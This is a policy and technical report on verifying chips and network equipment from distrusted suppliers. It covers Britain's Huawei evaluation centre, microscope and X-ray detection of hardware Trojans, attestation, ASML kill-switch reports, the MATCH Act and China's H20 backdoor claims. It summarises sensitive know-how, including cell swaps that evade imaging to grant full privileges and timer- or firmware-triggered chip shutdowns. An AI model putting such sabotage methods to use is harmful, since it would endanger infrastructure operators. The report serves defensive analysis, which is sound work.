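Operators' fault records rarely show whether a failure was deliberate, so a cautious buyer has to examine the equipment itself. Inspectors have read suppliers' source code, photographed chips under microscopes and measured their electrical behaviour. Devices can also report which firmware they run. These methods can find many accidental flaws and some tampering by third parties. They work poorly against a supplier that builds the same harmful change into every unit, because inspectors then have no clean unit for comparison.

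### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain has published unusually detailed results of one such effort. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the British government about its equipment in British telecoms networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed high-level British security clearance, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say on which products they examined. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year.

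The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, but network equipment runs a binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler makes from the source. To show that the code they had read matched what the equipment ran, the inspectors had to build the product themselves and get an equivalent binary. This was very hard because Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could turn the same source into different binaries. By the end of 2018, the inspectors had confirmed a repeatable build for only one of four trial products, and no British operator could install that version.

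HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre later matched eight product builds, but as a special project rather than as a routine result of how Huawei made software. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, and the inspectors had to analyse each version separately. Even a perfect match shows only that the inspectors have read the right code, which may still be unsafe.

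In 2018, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. One release of Huawei's 4G base station software contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. A later release had only six full copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Programmers had also redefined the name of a safe memory function so that it called an unsafe one, which could mislead anyone checking the code.

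The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. That is a sensible explanation for hundreds of basic mistakes, though a deliberate one would be easy to hide among them.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence fell as the centre learned more. In its first annual report, for 2014–15, the board advised the government that the centre had met its duty to provide assurance that any risks were "sufficiently mitigated". From 2018, the board offered only limited assurance (HCSEC Oversight Board 2018). In 2020, Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, yet the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products (HCSEC Oversight Board 2021).

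Because of American sanctions, Huawei began replacing American components, and the inspectors expected the redesigned products to need more hardware analysis. In July 2020, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it feared it could no longer provide enough assurance about them. The government has not published the board's annual report since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*.

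A similar centre in China for Nvidia's firmware would also risk giving Chinese intelligence a way to attack American clusters. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. HCSEC normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance so that Britain could protect itself first. A Chinese centre could likewise delay telling Nvidia about a flaw, and Chinese intelligence could exploit it in the meantime. Nvidia and the American government would therefore have good reason to refuse, and there is no public sign that Nvidia has given China the access such a centre would need.

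### Comparing a chip with its design

Reading source code cannot reveal a change that a factory makes to the circuits. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a microscope could, using four chips from successive generations with features from 90 to 28 nanometres. Designers build such chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do something simple, such as inverting a bit.

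Puschner and colleagues report a test in which one group of researchers made each of four chips differ from its design file in ten places, to imitate four added cells and six replaced ones. A second group ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the cells with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the photographs with the design file. It found all 16 added cells, with 21 false alarms, and 21 of the 24 replaced cells. The three it missed were on the newest chip.

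Some of the same researchers later reanalysed the photographs in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026). They compared the positions of vias, the small vertical connections in a cell, with their average positions in up to 50 cells of the same type. This method found all 24 replaced cells.

| Chip generation | Cells on the chip | Imaging time | Replaced cells found, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Replaced cells found, 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
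|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2026 method did badly on false alarms at 65 nanometres because it mistook bright specks in the photographs for vias.

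Dorschel and colleagues also found that on all four chips, some cells with different functions looked the same, or almost the same, from the back. Better photographs alone would not solve this problem. Their method could not tell apart five pairs of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. In four of these pairs, one cell passes on a bit unchanged and the other inverts it. The researchers used such pairs to design a backdoor in Ibex, a small processor, though they did not manufacture the processor. Swapping two cells made the 28-nanometre version treat every program as if it had full privileges.

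A designer could avoid the nine cell types in these pairs while worsening area, speed or power by less than 0.05%. The buyer of a finished chip cannot. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in newer generations.

AI accelerators are also far larger than the test chips. The images of the 28-nanometre chip covered slightly less than one square millimetre, while Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single H100, and the H100's smaller features would require finer images. If the 2026 method raised false alarms at the same rate as on the 28-nanometre chip, it would raise about 62,000 on a chip with a billion cells.

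Both studies assume that the original design is clean and that the inspector has it. These assumptions fit a chip designer that distrusts its factory, such as Huawei, which could compare its TSMC-made dies with its own design files. But a Chinese buyer of Nvidia accelerators has no design file and would have little reason to trust one that Nvidia supplied.

### X-rays and electrical measurements

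X-rays can show a chip's inner layers without removing them one by one. Tomas Aidukas of Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute and colleagues imaged a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres (*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*). Collecting the data took 40 hours at a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays. An upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce this to an hour, according to Physics Today (2024).

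The Swiss method records 14,000 points a second, so 40 hours would cover a cube about 5 micrometres across. Covering the area of an H100 to that depth would take about 33 million such cubes, or 3,700 years even at an hour each. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that these methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection, and are working on faster ones that exploit the regular layout of chips.

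Few buyers have a synchrotron, but *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory instrument built at NIST, the American standards institute. The instrument imaged roughly 1,200 cubic micrometres of an old 130-nanometre chip in about ten hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. The team first had to thin the chip to a few micrometres of circuitry and silicon, so a buyer could not use a chip after testing it this way.

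Commercial X-ray machines typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, which is too coarse to show transistors but fine enough to inspect a circuit board, whose copper tracks are tens of micrometres wide. American companies that have boards made in China to their own designs can also compare the boards with a trusted design file. They can therefore find an added chip on a Chinese board more easily than Chinese buyers can find an added circuit in an American accelerator. Separate communication devices, like those that inspectors reportedly found in Chinese inverters and cranes, are even easier to find.

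The high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators is harder to inspect than a single chip because it is built in stacks. Each stack contains several memory dies, usually on top of a control die, and sits beside the processor on a shared base called an interposer. An inspector with an electron microscope would have to take the stack apart and prepare each die separately. X-rays can pass through the whole stack, but reconstructing fine detail takes far longer when many layers overlap.

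Electrical tests are much cheaper and leave the chip intact, so a buyer can apply them to every unit. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes electrical fingerprinting, which checks chips for unusual leakage currents, timing or power use. But clean chips also vary in these measurements, and that variation can hide a circuit as small as Amgain and colleagues' Trojan. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical testing but warn that a Trojan with a rare enough trigger could pass it.

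*ChipletQuake* (2025) tests devices made of several dies by measuring the impedance of their power supply network, which changes slightly if someone has altered a neighbouring die or the interposer. It can detect small alterations even while they are inactive. The experiments used FPGAs, whose owner can load the measuring circuit. A GPU buyer cannot add such a circuit and would have to trust one that the vendor had built in.

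### How many chips to test

A buyer can afford to destroy only a sample of its chips. Suppose that a saboteur has altered 100 chips in a shipment of 100,000, or 0.1%, and that the buyer tests 1,000 chips at random. Each altered chip has a 99% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all 100 escape is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the buyer finds at least one about 63% of the time. In general, if the buyer tests *n* of *N* chips and *k* are altered, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

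1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

| Altered chips out of 100,000 | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If the inspector recognises only half of them, 1,000 tests have about a 39% chance of finding at least one of the 100 altered chips, and 3,000 tests have about a 78% chance. Imaging one H100 completely would take three and a half years of microscope time, so imaging 1,000 would take 3,500 years. Sampling is more realistic for small chips such as those in BMCs.

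Cheap electrical tests could reduce the number of chips that inspectors need to destroy. Suppose a shipment of 100,000 chips contains 100 altered ones, and an electrical test flags half of the altered chips and 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 50 altered chips and 1,000 clean ones. If inspectors then picked 100 of the flagged chips at random for destructive testing, they would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one altered chip.

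Sampling works best against a saboteur who has altered many units but not all of them. Someone who intercepts a shipment may need to alter only a few, because one slow machine can delay a whole training run. Ten altered chips might be enough, and testing 1,000 chips at random would probably miss all ten.

If the change is in the design, every sample contains it, so comparing samples with each other will not reveal it. The inspector needs a trusted reference, such as a design file from an independent source or a chip that the saboteur had reason to leave clean. China could discreetly buy an accelerator meant for an American customer and compare it with the same model from a Chinese shipment, which might expose a change made only to Chinese units. This would not help with a China-only model such as the H20, or with an implant that is in every unit but acts only on Chinese targets.

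### What a signed firmware report can prove

Attestation can be used on every device without destroying any of them. The buyer checks each device's signed report against the vendor's certificate and looks for the firmware's hash on the vendor's list of approved versions.

But the vendor designed the circuit that computes the firmware's hash, certified the key that signs it and wrote the list of approved hashes. A dishonest vendor could therefore add the hash of malicious firmware to the list. It could also build a device that runs one version of the firmware and reports the hash of another. The buyer's check would succeed in both cases, even if the cryptography were strong.

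Attestation would be more useful to a distrustful buyer if the vendor had to publish a single list of firmware for all its customers. A Chinese operator could then check that it was running the same version as American cloud companies. A special version for China would stand out, so the vendor would have to hide any malicious code in every customer's firmware or make the hardware falsify the attestation report.

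In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a shared design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its identity key, checks its first firmware and signs its reports. Caliptra's circuit design and start-up code are public, so Chinese engineers can check them for mistakes as easily as American engineers can. The design also lets the chip's owner add a second signature to Caliptra's own firmware, which can stop the vendor from changing that firmware without the owner's approval.

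But a public design does not prove that a particular chip matches it. Ibex's design is public too, and the two swapped cells in Dorschel and colleagues' version would have been invisible to their microscope method. Caliptra also covers only a small part of an accelerator. It can report a hash of the remaining firmware, but the buyer can't read that firmware unless the vendor publishes it.

Independent review could partly fill this gap. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, launched a review programme called S.A.F.E. in 2023. Approved security companies examine a vendor's firmware and publish a short report with the hash of the version they reviewed. An operator can then compare that hash with the one from attestation. The reviewers must still confirm that the source code they read produced the firmware binary, which took HCSEC years with Huawei. The vendor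 also chooses and pays the reviewer, so a Chinese buyer would have to trust a company working for the supplier it suspects.

### China's reviews and approved products

China reviews foreign products but publishes far less about its findings than Britain did. Under rules in force since February 2022, operators of critical infrastructure must apply for a cybersecurity review before buying network products that could affect national security. The reviewers consider whether someone could use the product to control or disrupt the infrastructure. They also consider whether politics, diplomacy or trade could interrupt supplies, so a product can fail the review without having a technical flaw.

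In the best-known case, the Chinese regulator announced a review of products from the American memory maker Micron in March 2023 and reported "relatively serious" security problems seven weeks later. It told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, but did not publish the flaws, the affected models or the method of testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the regulator found real flaws or was retaliating for American export controls.

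China also publishes lists of approved products. In December 2023, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state testing body, issued its first list of "secure and reliable" processors and operating systems. All 18 processors came from Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that applicants had to submit their development documents and code, and that a main criterion was how much of the design and production took place in China.

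Approval on this basis reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, but it does not show that inspectors found a product free of implants. Hygon, one of the approved companies, developed its processors from technology licensed from AMD.

### Isolation and refused updates

A buyer that cannot verify its hardware can still isolate it. The NCSC judged that most British operators' network layouts made the flaws in Huawei's equipment harder to exploit, because outsiders could not easily reach the vulnerable devices. An AI developer can similarly keep its BMCs and switches off any network the vendor can reach, and refuse new firmware.

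Known flaws stay open while outdated software remains in use, and British operators needed a long time to deal with it. Many of Huawei's circuit boards ran an old operating system from another company, which ended mainstream support in 2020. Operators and Huawei had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% a year later. A further 23% had reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% still to fix. Engineers often had to visit the equipment, and American sanctions probably made it harder for Huawei to get support for the old software in the meantime.

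Accepting updates has risks even if the vendor is honest. In 2019, Huawei fixed critical flaws in its broadband equipment but introduced another major problem in doing so.

Whether the operator of an AI cluster should refuse firmware updates depends partly on which attacker the operator fears most. Refusing them protects the cluster from a vendor that was honest at the time of sale but later comes under government pressure. However, it also helps any other intruder who can reach the machines and knows the flaws that newer firmware has fixed.

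## Reports that chipmaking machines can be disabled remotely

An operator that isolates its cluster and refuses every update will still need new accelerators, and the factories that make them depend on foreign suppliers. The most important is ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. According to a press report, ASML can remotely switch off some of its machines, but the report was about machines in Taiwan. The United States can put pressure on factories in China more slowly and publicly by stopping toolmakers from servicing the machines they have already sold there.

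### What Bloomberg reported in May 2024

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable TSMC's most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two sources said that American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Two others said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could disable the machines remotely. According to the full report, which TechCentral carried, the Netherlands had also simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

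The shut-off applied to ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost more than €200 million each. The sources said that ASML could force a shut-off as part of the regular servicing and updates the machines need. Bloomberg gave no further technical detail and did not say whether TSMC would have to cooperate.

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. ASML also declined to discuss a kill switch with The Register, though it confirmed that its machines need a lot of maintenance. Neither company appears to have confirmed or denied the report since. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had already hinted at something similar when he told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable", though a factory that lost its foreign parts and engineers would stop working even without a kill switch.

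Two days after the report, a Taiwanese lawmaker asked the technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about it. Wu replied that operators can remotely stop any machine that is online, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). This was a general remark about modern factories, so it does not confirm that ASML has such a switch. The Next Web's *Chip wars* (2024) notes that ASML's own software controls all its lithography machines, which makes a remote stop plausible. The claim about ASML still rests on unnamed people describing what the company told officials, and ASML had an interest in reassuring them.

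Even if the report is accurate, it is weak evidence that chipmaking machines in China can be disabled remotely. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there, and Bloomberg's sources did not describe a remote shut-off for the older machines it has sold to Chinese factories. ASML would also be using the shut-off to keep a friendly customer's machines from an invader, probably with that customer's agreement, whereas a saboteur would be acting against the customer.

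A shut-off in Taiwan would also seriously harm the United States. A TSMC executive said that week that the company made 99% of the world's AI accelerators. Disabling its EUV machines would therefore cut off future chips for American clusters without affecting Huawei's Chinese-made chips.

### Why the machines need their maker

A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate to print one layer of a chip. Each wafer (the silicon disc that is later cut into chips) needs dozens of layers, and each must line up with the ones below to within a few nanometres. EUV machines make their light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and the tin gradually dirties the mirrors. The older immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Both kinds drift out of adjustment, and their parts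 wear out.

| Help from the maker | What it provides | Likely effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware updates | Fixes and new functions | The machine keeps running, with its existing faults |
| Calibration | Correct alignment and focus | More chips on each wafer are defective |
| Spare parts | Lasers, optics, pumps and sensors | The machine stops when a part fails that the factory cannot replace |
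| Remote diagnosis | The maker's records of similar faults | Repairs take longer |
| Engineers at the factory | Experience with difficult repairs | The factory's own staff have to learn by trial and error |

Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves under joint service contracts. These contracts give a customer access to its machines' systems and probably make it less vulnerable to losing ASML's service.

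A remote shut-off, if it exists, would stop every connected machine at once. Ending service would stop machines gradually, at a rate that depends on the factory's skill and stock of parts. Suppose that each month 2% of a factory's working machines suffer a failure only the maker can repair. After *m* months, a share of 0.98^*m* would still work. The factory could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines. If each machine it stripped supplied enough parts to repair three others, it would lose only a quarter as many.

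| Failures that only the maker can repair | Working after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a month | 78% | 62% | 48% |
| 2% a month, reusing parts | 94% | 89% | 83% |
| 5% a month | 54% | 29% | 16% |
| 5% a month, reusing parts | 86% | 74% | 64% |

The true failure rates are not public. Reusing parts would also work less well if the same component failed in every machine, as might happen with a laser or pump that wears out on a predictable schedule.

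A toolmaker's service access could also be used for covert sabotage. Someone who can recalibrate a machine could in principle shift its alignment slightly, so that more chips fail their tests or wear out early. There is no report that ASML or any other toolmaker has done this. Factories measure every layer closely, so they would probably notice poor alignment, but they might not realize it was deliberate.

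### The withdrawal of October 2022

The best evidence about what happens when toolmakers leave comes from export rules the US Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022. The rules required American companies, citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, flash memory with 128 layers or more, or main memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below.

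The effect was most visible at YMTC, a flash memory maker in Wuhan. The Wall Street Journal reported that within days, the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research had withdrawn staff based there, paused support for machines already in use and stopped installing new ones. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rules. Lam expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales in 2023.

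Chinese factories making older kinds of chips could still buy American machines and have them serviced. The United States quickly gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix one-year permission to keep supplying their own factories in China. The ban on personal support applied only to Americans, so non-American engineers from ASML and Japanese toolmakers could also keep working in China.

YMTC reportedly laid off up to a tenth of its staff within a few months, but it did not close. In July 2023, nine months after the withdrawal, a consumer drive containing a 232-layer YMTC chip went on sale. TechInsights described the chip as the most advanced flash memory it had seen in a product. In August, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Bloomberg reported that SMIC had made the processor using older ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers.

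These products show that the factories kept working, but the withdrawal may still have greatly reduced their output and delayed their expansion. YMTC had developed its 232-layer chip before the rules, SMIC had already made simpler 7-nanometre chips, and both could use machines and parts they had bought earlier. Neither company published how many machines stood idle or how many chips it had to discard.

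The episode is also weak evidence of what a complete withdrawal would do. KLA and Lam make machines for inspecting, etching and coating wafers, some of which have Chinese or Japanese alternatives. ASML, the hardest supplier to replace, largely stayed. A factory that can manage for nine months without American engineers might do much worse if Dutch and Japanese engineers left too.

### From Dutch licences to the MATCH Act

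The American government tried to close this gap by persuading its allies. In April 2024, it was reportedly urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before Dutch export controls took effect that January (Fortune, 2024). In August, the Dutch government was reportedly planning not to renew ASML's licences to maintain its best DUV machines in China and supply parts for them (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China*). ASML's service business in China continued, and lawmakers in Washington were still trying to stop it two years later.

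Chinese factories use these older DUV machines to make Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators. The machines print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and produces fewer good chips (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). Repeated exposures also take more machine time and leave less room for alignment error, so these factories probably depend more on good maintenance than those with EUV machines. The consultancy CTS estimates that Chinese factories have 343 of ASML's immersion DUV machines (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain."

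The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would use that dependence. The original House bill, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would give allies 150 days to adopt controls matching America's. If they did not, the American government would have to impose its own controls on their companies, including a licence requirement for all servicing at "covered" factories and a policy of refusing those licences.

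The bill defines servicing broadly. It includes both remote and in-person help, from installation, calibration and repair to software updates, training and maintenance advice. The covered factories include those in China that make advanced chips, any that Huawei or Hua Hong has ever owned, and those of Chinese toolmakers. Existing foreign-owned factories, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would generally be exempt.

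The claim to jurisdiction is just as broad. The controls could apply to a foreign machine with any amount of American content, or one containing chips designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such chips. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States lacks jurisdiction over ASML's hub and is trying to obtain it through the parts in ASML's machines.

Several versions of the servicing rule followed.

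| Version | Time for allies to act | Rule on servicing covered factories |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April 2026 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | Licence required, with a policy of denial |
| Substitute House text, 20 April 2026 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Licence required; standard for decisions unclear |
| Negotiated version, as reported on 4 December 2026 | 150 days | American permission required; no outright ban |

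The uncertainty in the second row comes from the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Its main clause on servicing requires a licence but drops the policy of denial. A later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard" as exports, which might mean a presumption of denial. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 that month.

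In December, as congressional leaders prepared to add the bill to the annual defence package, Faisal reported that negotiators had softened the servicing ban to a requirement for American permission. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since the original ban was also a licence requirement, with an instruction to refuse. Its effect depends on whether the final text, still unreleased at the time, includes that instruction or a presumption of denial. If officials can decide freely, they could let ASML continue servicing for years and then refuse the next licence during a crisis. A government that wanted to put pressure on China might find this more useful than a ban, because it could still threaten to cut off servicing.

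Some observers expect the United States to grant servicing licences even if the bill becomes law, because a severe fall in Chinese chip production could raise prices worldwide. Many of the 343 machines make chips for cars and household goods, which the United States also buys.

### The Dutch, European, Chinese and ASML positions

The Dutch government accepts that uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology are dangerous but objects to American law deciding what a Dutch company may do. Sjoerdsma (2026), the trade minister, told parliament in May that the Netherlands judges each licence application separately and that export control is not an export ban. The foreign ministry later called such American measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In late November, the government said it was working with Germany,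 France and the European Commission, and would ask the United States not to apply the restrictions if they became law (EconoTimes, 2026, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, on the debate in parliament).

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Jetten argues that lithography is one of the few technologies both the United States and China depend on Europe for, and that America would also suffer if ASML lost its position. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The quotation comes from *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily that uses the European objections to argue that America is alienating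 its allies.

China could punish compliance with the MATCH Act. Regulations its State Council issued on 7 April 2026 allow it to retaliate against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. In June, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that China had announced a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help to enforce such laws. ASML might face Chinese penalties if it broke a service contract because of the MATCH Act, but honouring the contract would break American law. IO+ reports that China is also expected to further restrict exports of critical raw materials, a form of pressure it used against Japan in 2010.

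ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster. ASML has a large commercial interest in this argument. It expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and servicing and upgrading installed machines worldwide brought in about 28% of its third-quarter sales. But the argument has some outside support, because a state-owned Chinese firm was already trying to mass-produce immersion DUV machines by July, according to a Reuters report cited by Euronext. Other critics say that Chinese factories without service might take apart, modify and copy the machines they have.

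John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the bill, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market anyway. If so, continued service only postpones the loss of influence. Both sides may be right, since China wants its own machines whatever the United States does, but a factory manager with reliable Dutch service has less reason to risk production on an unproven Chinese machine.

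### From the factory to the cluster

Disabling a chip factory does nothing to accelerators that are already in use. The clusters keep training, and they only miss the chips that would have arrived later. The delay depends on how many chips have already passed the disabled machines. These are rough assumptions for an AI accelerator:

| Stage after the disabled machines | Time |
|---|---|
| Remaining work on wafers that no longer need those machines | 0–2 months |
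| Packaging with memory, and testing | 1–2 months |
| Assembly into servers | 1–2 months |
| Delivery, installation and testing at the data centre | 1–3 months |
| Total | 3–9 months |

An instant stop would strand most wafers in the factory partway through production, because each one returns to lithography so many times. The three or four months that a wafer often takes to make would therefore not protect the buyer. Stocks of finished chips would lengthen the delay before the stop affected new clusters. With six months' supply in a warehouse, the buyer could keep opening new clusters for 9 to 15 months.

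Suppose a country's total computing power would otherwise double every year, the delay is six months, and the country has no stocks or other suppliers. If every factory stopped instantly and permanently, the country's computing power would grow for six months and then stay at 1.41 (2^0.5) times its original level. If service ended instead and 2% of the machines failed for good each month, output would fall gradually, in proportion to the number of machines still working.

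| Time since the stop or the end of service | Shortfall after an instant stop | Shortfall after service ends |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 29% | 2% |
| 2 years | 65% | 12% |

Neither method could interrupt a training run like Meta's 54-day one, which would finish before the first missing delivery. Both would do little for a government that expected a rival to reach superintelligence within months, the situation that most concerns Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about cutting off AI hardware for years matters more in a longer contest, in which a 12% shortfall after two years could keep growing.

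The delay also gives the target time to respond. It could move its existing accelerators from serving customers to training, rent foreign computing power or buy smuggled chips. A Chinese cluster built with Nvidia accelerators would lose nothing if SMIC's machines stopped, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips.

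## Accusations by China and Iran against American vendors

China and Iran have accused American companies of selling them equipment that the United States can secretly track or switch off. China raised this concern about Nvidia's H20 accelerator in July 2025, and Iranian media claimed in April 2026 that American network equipment had failed during an attack. Neither government appears to have published an examination of any device.

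### The summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. It told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20 chips sold to China and to submit supporting documents, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The statement left unclear whether the CAC suspected accidental flaws or deliberate implants, since the phrase covers both.

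The CAC cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking and location features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. It did not claim to have tested an H20 or found either function in one.

Some English versions of the statement were stronger than the Chinese original. In the version Schneier quoted, experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely. Ma and Wu's article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少*, uses the original wording, which means only that the technology is mature, and a company can have mature technology without putting it in a particular product.

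Geopolitechs explains that a summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and that the fine for failing to fix a security risk would have been at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). Nvidia had more to fear from a formal cybersecurity review like the one Micron failed in 2023. The CAC published its verdict on Micron about seven weeks after announcing the review, but it does not appear to have published any finding on the H20 in the sixteen months after the summons.

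The CAC's silence is hard to interpret, because a summons does not have to lead to a ruling. The CAC may have found nothing, accepted Nvidia's explanation or kept a discovery secret. It may also have lost interest, since the authorities were already discouraging companies from using the H20 by 12 August, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

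### How state media described a backdoor

On 21 July, before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and control them with special signals. On 1 August, a commentary entitled "Nvidia, How Can We Trust You?" demanded "convincing security proof", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence*.

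Media around the world attributed the commentary to People's Daily, the Communist Party newspaper, whose formal commentaries reflect the views of China's leaders. The China Media Project found that it never appeared in the print edition. Meng Fanzhe, one of the paper's commentary editors, wrote it for a WeChat account in a chatty style, with a video. The commentary is therefore weaker evidence of the leadership's views than the headlines suggested.

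The most detailed claims came on 10 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) describes a circuit in the H20's power management that could cut the power or make the voltage unstable. A timer or a temperature reading could trigger it without any outside signal. Alternatively, the start-up firmware could check the chip's location or licence and refuse to start. A backdoor could also stay inactive until an update to CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, since users have to install new drivers to get new features.

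All of these are technically plausible, and the article is right that a saboteur could disable every H20 with little harm outside China, because Nvidia sells the chip almost exclusively there. The article's main example, a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use, is less convincing. That is only 21 days of constant use, so H20s that arrived before the United States blocked sales in April 2025 had probably passed the limit long before August, and the article reports no such failures. An H20 in constant use since that April would have run for more than 14,000 hours by December 2026, long enough to set off a one-year timer but not a three-year one.

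Yuyuan Tantian described what an American saboteur could do but reported no test of an H20. It relied mainly on the CNAS report on governable chips and on Congressman Bill Foster, who had said that the technology for locating and disabling chips was ready. Foster's planned bill would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting, but the Chip Security Act introduced in Congress focuses on smuggling.

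According to Yuyuan Tantian, CNAS found that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Intel already had many of the functions that government controls would need. A chip can have a function that a licence lock needs, such as a signature check at start-up, without having a licence lock. CNAS was also proposing that the United States introduce such controls, which suggests its researchers did not know of any already operating in Nvidia's chips.

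Experts told Ma and Wu that American agencies could add a backdoor without the manufacturer's knowledge. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said investigators could not quickly check the H20 because Nvidia keeps most of its design secret, along with the source code of its main drivers and firmware. Microscope studies of much smaller chips support Liu's claim that a quick check is not possible. This difficulty reasonably explains China's lack of proof, but it also means the experts could not have known whether the H20 had a backdoor.

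### Nvidia's reply

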